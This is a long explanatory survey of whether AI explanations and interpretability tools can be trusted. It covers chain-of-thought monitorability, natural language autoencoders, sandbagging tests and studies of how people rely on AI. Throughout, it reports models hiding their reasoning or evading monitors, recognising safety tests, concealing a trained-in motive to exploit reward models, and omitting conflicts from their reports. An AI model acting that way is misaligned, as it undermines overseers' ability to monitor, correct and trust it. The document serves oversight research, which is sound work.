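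Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view. However, the review relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it did neither.

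METR had much more access for its next assessment, but could publish less of what it learned. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders have little means of checking whether the models had crossed it.

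METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. Sometimes it can offer more reassurance. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Readers can then tell whether the missing material matters without learning what it is.

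A summary can also mislead by accident. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one in a survey about its internal use of AI. METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anyone who heard only that METR agreed would not know that it had found the report's evidence inadequate.

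Most people hear about these documents through the press, which shortens them further. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, which had risen from "very low" to "low". Its reporter thought the most serious disclosure was in a later section, which revealed that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months.

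### Asking readers to predict

One way to test a summary is to ask people who have read it to predict what the model will do in cases they have not seen. Hong and colleagues describe earlier studies that measured interpretability this way, for example by timing people as they predicted a model's output. One of these studies suggested that simpler and more transparent models do not necessarily give people better mental models, and that transparency can make it harder for people to correct the model's mistakes.

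For the bird program, an experimenter could randomly give some people the original hand-off note and others a version that mentions the woodpeckers. Both groups would then see new photographs and predict the program's answers. The experimenter must ask what the program will answer, because asking which bird is in the photograph would test knowledge of birds.

The choice of photographs matters too. If the program is right on 90% of them, a reader who assumes that it is always right will predict 90% of its results correctly without learning anything from the note. If the photographs are chosen so that the program is right on half of them, the same reader scores 50%. Some of the photographs should show species that the note does not mention, to check whether the woodpecker warning makes readers distrust the program on every bird.

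In a hand-off, this test avoids the curse of knowledge because the builder no longer has to guess what colleagues don't know. The builder also makes the predictions, and the two teams compare results. If only the new team is wrong, the note probably left out something the builder knew. If both are wrong, the builder also has something to learn about the model.

An algorithm can test a summary in place of a human reader. The 2022 survey describes work by Lage and colleagues (2019), who compared ways of choosing examples by measuring how well an algorithm could reconstruct the rest of an agent's policy from them. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but people may generalise differently. Someone who sees a car brake for a lorry will expect it to brake for a bus, while an algorithm may need to see both. Lage and colleagues therefore argue for fitting summaries to the people who will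 use them.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes an AI assistant that would turn questions about a model into tests that anyone could run. One such question is whether a model does worse on purpose when it knows it is being evaluated. In Steinhardt's example, a program generates 20 tasks and gives the model each task twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average. A person can rerun the program to check the result. But the program tests only one label, so it would miss a model that recognises evaluations by other signs. The assistant was still a plan when Steinhardt described it in July 2026.

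Catastrophes are too rare to test whether a risk report helps readers predict them, so risk reports need a different test. One group of reviewers could read the public version of a report and another the internal version, and both could estimate what share of planted incidents the developer's monitoring would catch. If the public group's estimates were consistently higher, the material left out of the public version would have misled them. The developer could then run its monitoring on the planted incidents to see how far off each group was.

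## Can AI systems explain other models in plain words, and can the words be trusted?

GPT-5.6 Sol captioned charts for Truss and colleagues from the finished charts and some notes, so its captions could contain little about the model being studied that the researchers didn't already know. Other systems use the model more directly. A language model can write out its reasoning as it works, and a second model can turn the first one's activations into sentences. An assistant could also take someone's question about a model and write an experiment to answer it. These systems produce text that an auditor can read even if they can't interpret a list of activations. But an explanation can be fluent and still be false, and it is useful only if it is faithful to what caused the model's output.

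### The reasoning a model writes down

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of working in plain language, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that prompting a model to think out loud improves its abilities and moves more of the relevant computation into words. However, ordinary training favours text that looks helpful and harmless, which affects the working as well as the answer.

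Developers can avoid some of this pressure with reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. The training rewards only the final result, not the chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that such training doesn't directly reward hiding anything in the chain of thought. Pachocki also says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

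A model with no incentive to hide a factor may still leave it out, because nothing in this kind of training makes the model write the factor down if it can reach the answer without doing so. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, for such omissions. The researchers added a hint about the answer to a question, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, and checked whether a model that used the hint mentioned it. For example, if a model answers B without a hint but C when a hint points to C, the hint very probably caused the change. An explanation that leaves out the hint is therefore unfaithful, even if the rest of it sounds sensible.

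When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, while R1 did so 39% of the time. METR repeated the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within the margin of error, according to IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time*.

That headline overstates the result. A model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. The Decoder reports that models obscured their reasoning more often on tasks that needed little of it. The researchers concluded that reading the chain of thought can catch common problems but is not a reliable safety check on its own. But if a model can't do a long calculation silently, it has to write out the steps, and a reader can follow them. This is probably why OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading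 the chain of thought as far more effective for spotting misbehaviour than reading actions and outputs alone.

This advantage shrinks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and more jargon-heavy than that of earlier models. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) stated that Claude Mythos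 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

Jargon is a smaller problem than missing reasoning, because a patient reader or another model can translate jargon but not reasoning that the model never wrote. Pachocki gives three causes for the decline at OpenAI. Models have become much more capable without any written reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning they do write. That reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which again puts pressure on the reasoning to look presentable.

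A chain of thought can predict what a model will do without revealing why. For example, a model can copy answer C from a hint and then write an argument for C that leaves out the hint, so its reasoning matches its answer but doesn't explain it. Anthropic called the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 a good reflection of the model's later behaviour. That seems to support trusting the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning reveals why the model behaved as it did.

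How much outsiders learn about this trend depends on what developers report. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that about forty researchers, including Pachocki, signed the 2025 position paper asking developers to measure how far people can monitor a model's reasoning and to publish the results. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples would not reveal reasoning that took place only in the activations.

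### Asking a second model about activations

Probes can recover some of this unwritten information, but each probe detects only the property its maker chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a weighted sum of learned components without anyone choosing the properties first, but a person or a model must then work out what each component represents.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher might ask what language the model's input is in, or whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a varied set of tasks in *Activation Oracles*. The oracles also worked on kinds of problem that were not in their training, and they matched or beat the best existing methods on benchmarks for auditing models.

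An oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. For example, they can instruct a model to steer a conversation towards quantum paradoxes, record its activations in later turns, and train the oracle to describe what the model is doing there. They can't supply correct answers about what a model computes without being told to, which is usually what an auditor wants to know, so the oracle has to generalise to those cases from its training examples.

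The question can also contain clues that let the oracle guess an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question changed the scores of the researchers' own oracles by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but false account of an unrelated topic, memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both faults worse.

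### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs neither a question nor an answer key. An autoencoder compresses something and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this method is text. The method uses three copies of the same language model.

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, reads some text. The researchers record its activation $h$ at one token (a word or part of a word) in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
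2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with $h$ inserted where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads $z$, without access to $h$ or the original text, and produces its own list of numbers, $\hat h$.
4. A score measures how close $\hat h$ is to $h$.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

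$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. A reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the squared error is 0.50 for the average activation and 0.15 for the reconstruction, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

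At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start with ordinary supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model reading each passage would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

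Reinforcement learning then improves the explanations without any more summaries. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several explanations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, training makes text like the third more likely and text like the first less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on these explanations to reduce its errors. The finished autoencoders in the study reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. They take a lot of compute to run, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

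### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

The score never compares the explanation with the facts. Suppose that the verbaliser swapped "Russian" and "Spanish" everywhere, and that the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. If $\pi$ is the swap and $R$ is the original reconstructor, the new reconstructor computes $R(\pi^{-1}(\cdot))$, and the error is

$$\lVert h - R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))\rVert^2 = \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

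The score is the same, although every explanation that mentions either language is now false. Any other reversible code would also leave the score unchanged, even one that looks like gibberish. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text did become garbled while the score kept rising. The summaries give both models a shared starting point in normal English, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far.

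Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code by paraphrasing finished explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered versions, so it seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text, at least after the amount of training they used. They think a code could eventually develop with much more training.

False details are a more common problem, because a detail can be wrong and still help the reconstructor. In one test, the target model was reading a passage about Korean historical records, and the verbaliser named a particular royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name still helped because Korean royal history is close to the passage's topic. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing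 false claims related to the topic damaged it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences held only on average, and the change in score for a single claim is too noisy for an auditor to judge whether that claim is true.

The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation suggests a story about blackmail, the verbaliser could fill in what a character in it would plausibly think. The supervised stage may encourage this, since the summaries were guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

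An explanation can also be true but leave out something important. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and that part might contain the fact an auditor needs. A model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) may be unable to describe the trigger even though simpler tools can detect it in the activations.

### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text hardly changed during training, while the quality of the writing fell. For one rhyming couplet about a rabbit, the verbaliser quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Broad claims, such as that a passage was about Korean dynastic history, were right more often than specific names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

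Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises people to look for themes that recur across explanations instead of relying on single claims, and to confirm important findings by other methods. This is sensible, but recurring themes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the explanations are not independent. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and the same verbaliser explains them all, so a bias it learned in training could appear in every explanation.

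The evidence for the advice also comes only from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. People use the method for claims about what the model is computing. The advice may work for those claims too, but nobody can check them directly.

### Editing an explanation to see what happens

An indirect check is to change the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit". Explanations of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one of these explanations, changing rabbits to mice, carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the results, and added it to the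 model's activation:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

Adding a direction associated with mice might make a model mention mice whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the explanations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although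 the edit did not add any number to the text. This is good evidence that the explanations described something the model was using. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

In another case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a code-execution tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to an output, supported this by showing an early signal for numbers ending in 91 that outweighed the tool's result.

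The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Someone who read only the explanation at that token could have drawn a much more alarming conclusion.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test, passing the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and did not mention a test, but an explanation of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

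To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had the verbaliser explain the activation at each one. Another model then checked the explanations for references to a test. A transcript counted as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations contained a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

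| Transcripts | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Tests of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-action tests, Opus 4.6 never mentioned in writing that it might be taking a test.

The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If the explanations were independent, a 16% rate per transcript with 50 tokens sampled would mean that about one explanation in 290 referred to a test. Sampling 200 tokens would then raise the rate to about 50%, with no change in the model. The comparison with real conversations is more informative, because the researchers sampled those in the same way. But the subject of a conversation can also trigger the measure. It flagged two of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, and in both, people were designing tests.

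The measure also changed as expected when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more like real requests. For example, they turned a list of chemical measurements with four possible answers into a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. On 11 sets of tests, signs of awareness became rarer or stayed equally common after the rewriting, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested also changed the measure in the expected direction.

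On the blackmail test, though, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the autoencoder detected them. The 50 random tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, but even explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention one. Since the method missed suspicions the model had written down, it probably misses some unwritten ones too.

The SWE-bench figure has a different weakness. One explanation counted as a sign of awareness described the text as "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise a familiar format without treating the situation as a test. The figures are reasonable evidence that models recognise many tests without mentioning it, but they do not measure how often this happens or how much it changes the models' behaviour.

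### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help an auditor. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about a fictitious academic paper, which described 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. According to the paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

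The auditor was an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, in some conditions, use the autoencoder. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. Noticing odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, was not enough. In a typical success, the auditor noticed odd behaviour, read the explanations of the reply, and found the behaviour described there as a known reward-model bias.

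Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but most audits still failed. At a 12% success rate, ten independent audits would have about a 72% chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would have to work out which reports were correct.

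Real audits may be harder, because an auditor with a new model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found signs of the motive. Explanations from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number it found. When the auditor could search the early training data, it usually found the fictitious documents there almost at once, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

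### Turning a question into an experiment

An explanation of an activation gives people a claim to believe or doubt, whereas Transluce's proposed oversight assistant would produce a program they can run. The hint experiment, which compares a model's replies to the same question with and without a hint, has this form. Steinhardt lists a similar question for the assistant to answer: whether a chain of thought contributes to the model's answer or only justifies it afterwards.

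Under the plan, Transluce would train the assistant on a large collection of such programs and their results. Each program would change a model, perhaps with a new prompt, extra training or altered activations, and measure the effect. The assistant would learn to predict some of a program's results from the others. Running the program would give the correct answers, so nobody would have to label the data by hand. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that people can put any well-defined question about a model into this form.

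For example, the assistant could search for inputs to Steinhardt's program from the previous section, which tests for sandbagging (doing worse on purpose) on a given type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems. The assistant would work backwards from a large gap between the labelled and unlabelled answers and propose the types of task most likely to produce one. A person could then run the program on each type.

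Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be "wrong", because running a program shows what it outputs. But someone can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct output. In the example, Claude Opus 4.8 invents the tasks and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, grades the answers. If the grader can't recognise a subtle mistake, the program will report no gap even if the model is sandbagging.

Searching also produces false alarms. Suppose the label has no effect, and the difference between a task's two scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over 20 tasks then has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.67, so a gap above the program's threshold of 1.5 will occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. Among 1,000 types of task, about 13 would appear to show sandbagging. If the user runs the program again on those 13 with new tasks, most likely none will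 pass a second time. This check is easier than any an auditor has for a doubtful sentence from a verbaliser.

All of this was a plan in July 2026. Transluce intended to build the assistant in stages, checking at each stage whether the project was on course, and promised regular public updates. The autoencoder results come from working systems that Anthropic had already used to audit Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before their release.

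### Who checks the explainer?

Language models do much of the checking as well as the explaining. In the autoencoder study, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the starting summaries, Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims about the text were true, Sonnet 4.6 carried out the audits, and Opus 4.6 graded them. All four are Claude models, so a mistake they tend to share could pass through every stage. Two researchers checked samples of the grading, including 22 audit reports, but they were working with the method's developers and so were not independent reviewers. Anthropic released its code, along with trained autoencoders for several openly available models, so outsiders can repeat some of the tests.

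Simpler tools can provide another check. The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers with a single linear calculation for each layer, so it is much less able than a verbaliser to invent an explanation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a new version of the lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat this as an early result. If a verbaliser and the lens both report Russian, the concept is probably present in the activation. As with a probe, this does not show that the model used the concept. An intervention like the change from reward to penalty is better evidence of that.

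Readers may trust an explanation before such checks are done. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) warns that false statements from language models can seem correct until examined carefully. The style of the autoencoder's text adds to the risk, because a sentence such as "This feels like a constructed scenario" reads like a confession by the target model, although the verbaliser wrote it. Anthropic introduced the method to the public as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which encourages people to take the words literally, but the same article warns that the text can be wrong.

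Studies of captions and written explanations give some reason for concern. People preferred sentences and felt that they understood more, but the studies didn't test whether they did. Anthropic's audits can't show whether autoencoders affect people the same way, because the auditor was an AI agent.

An experiment could test whether accurate explanations make reviewers more confident than fluent but wrong ones. Reviewers would read agent transcripts, each with an autoencoder's explanation, decide whether the agent had recognised that it was being tested, and rate their confidence. For half the transcripts, the experimenter would secretly substitute an explanation from a different run of the same task. The substitute would cover the right subject just as fluently but describe the wrong activations. If reviewers were equally confident with both kinds, their confidence would come from the writing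 rather than from the explanation's accuracy.

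## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Confidence matters mainly because it affects decisions, such as whether to accept an answer, treat a patient or approve a loan. An explanation can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. To test for improvement, researchers give an explanation to only some people and compare the quality of the two groups' decisions. Most of these experiments have found little or no benefit, though a few recent ones have found a clear benefit.

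### Looking inside a price model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. In the first, all participants with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but the model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight. Participants also saw either how much each feature added to the price (a "clear" model) or just the prediction (a "black box").

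Participants guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by that test they understood their model best. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

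The researchers also included apartments whose prices the model got badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. Participants who were shown the $350,000 figure corrected this prediction less than those who were not. The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels and had the same result.

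In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction $m$, as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the final one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weights were about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, however, people with clear models corrected the large errors as well as everyone else did.

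Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look. Their fourth experiment tested this by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again did worse when they saw no warning. The difference disappeared among those who were warned, and people with either model corrected the errors more when they saw the warning.

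These results cover only laypeople and one kind of model, but professionals can also accept an explanation too readily. Vaughan's *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) that gave data scientists interpretability tools and a dataset with typical faults, such as missing values. One noticed that being exactly 38 years old had the largest positive influence on predicted income, and said, "Not sure why, but I guess if that's what's shown… makes sense." In a follow-up survey of 197 people, the researchers secretly altered the importance scores for some respondents. These respondents were less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but no more suspicious of the model or the tool.

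### A null result across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes in total, 142 of them from conditions with an explanation. Effect sizes are in Hedges' $g$, a difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. Around 0.2 is considered small and around 0.8 large.

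| People with AI, compared with | Explanation shown | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.25 | −0.21 |

AI help improved people's performance by about the same amount with or without an explanation. In both cases, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

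The number of experiments makes the null result look more decisive than it is. The 95% intervals for the two figures in the bottom row extend about 0.2 on either side, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit or harm. It also mostly compares experiments that had explanations with different experiments that did not, and their tasks and participants differed as well. The average could also be near zero because some explanations helped and others did harm.

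Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered far more. Cabrera and colleagues ran an experiment on warnings about an AI's weak spots. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On the bird task, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. An explanation would have to improve this ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

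### Explanations written by language models

The review only covers research up to mid-2023, so it offers little evidence about today's language models, which justify almost every answer fluently, whether or not the justification is faithful.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictitious model, half of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, or both.

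| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Wrong answers were popular because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

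Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, gave Brazil's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. People agreed with these wrong answers less often than with wrong answers that had a consistent explanation or none. The researchers had not introduced the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions may also have reduced agreement.

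More agreement can raise accuracy even if people become no better at spotting errors. If Theta is right with probability $p$, the figures in the table imply that adding an explanation changes the average score by

$$11.0\,p - 4.6\,(1-p)$$

percentage points. This is a gain of 3.2 points when half the answers are right and 9.4 when nine in ten are. A company that tests explanations only with an accurate model will therefore see a benefit, although telling people to accept every answer would produce a larger one. The cost appears when the model is wrong, which is when a person's judgement is most needed.

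*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and the rates for right answers.

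| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the two-sided arguments and the full reasoning led to the same share of correct judgements, and the gap between accepting right and wrong answers was 21 points for both. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, which makes them the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. But with only 25 people in each group, the standard error of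 a difference in accuracy between two groups is about 5 points, so even the improvement from 54% to 60% could be chance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness made people rely more on the AI's predictions but did not improve their accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

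By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT law-school admission test. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw an explanation scored 72.5% if a language model wrote it and 55.5% if human experts did. The model alone scored 60%, so people with its explanations did better than if they had copied its answers. When the model was wrong, they still found the right answer 47.5% of the time.

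An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants could not check, and Kim and colleagues' participants could check a population figure only if they had a source. This may explain why the results differ, but none of these experiments varied how easily people could check an explanation while keeping the task the same.

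### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers usually train language models to give answers that are correct or that people like. Neither goal rewards an explanation for helping its reader decide. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model specifically to write explanations that help readers decide. The reader's task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short text, and the explanations listed features to look for without giving a verdict.

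1. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw explanations by three leading language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, although language models are good at this task themselves.
2. They trained a simulator, a set of small neural networks, to predict from a text $x$ and an explanation $e$ how likely a person was to choose each answer.
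3. They had the language model Qwen 3.6 write eight explanations for each text and used reinforcement learning to favour those with the highest reward,

$$r = \log S(a = y \mid x, e),$$

where $S$ is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a person's decision $a$ matches the truth $y$. The logarithm puts most weight on texts that mislead people. Raising the chance of a correct decision from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 0.13.

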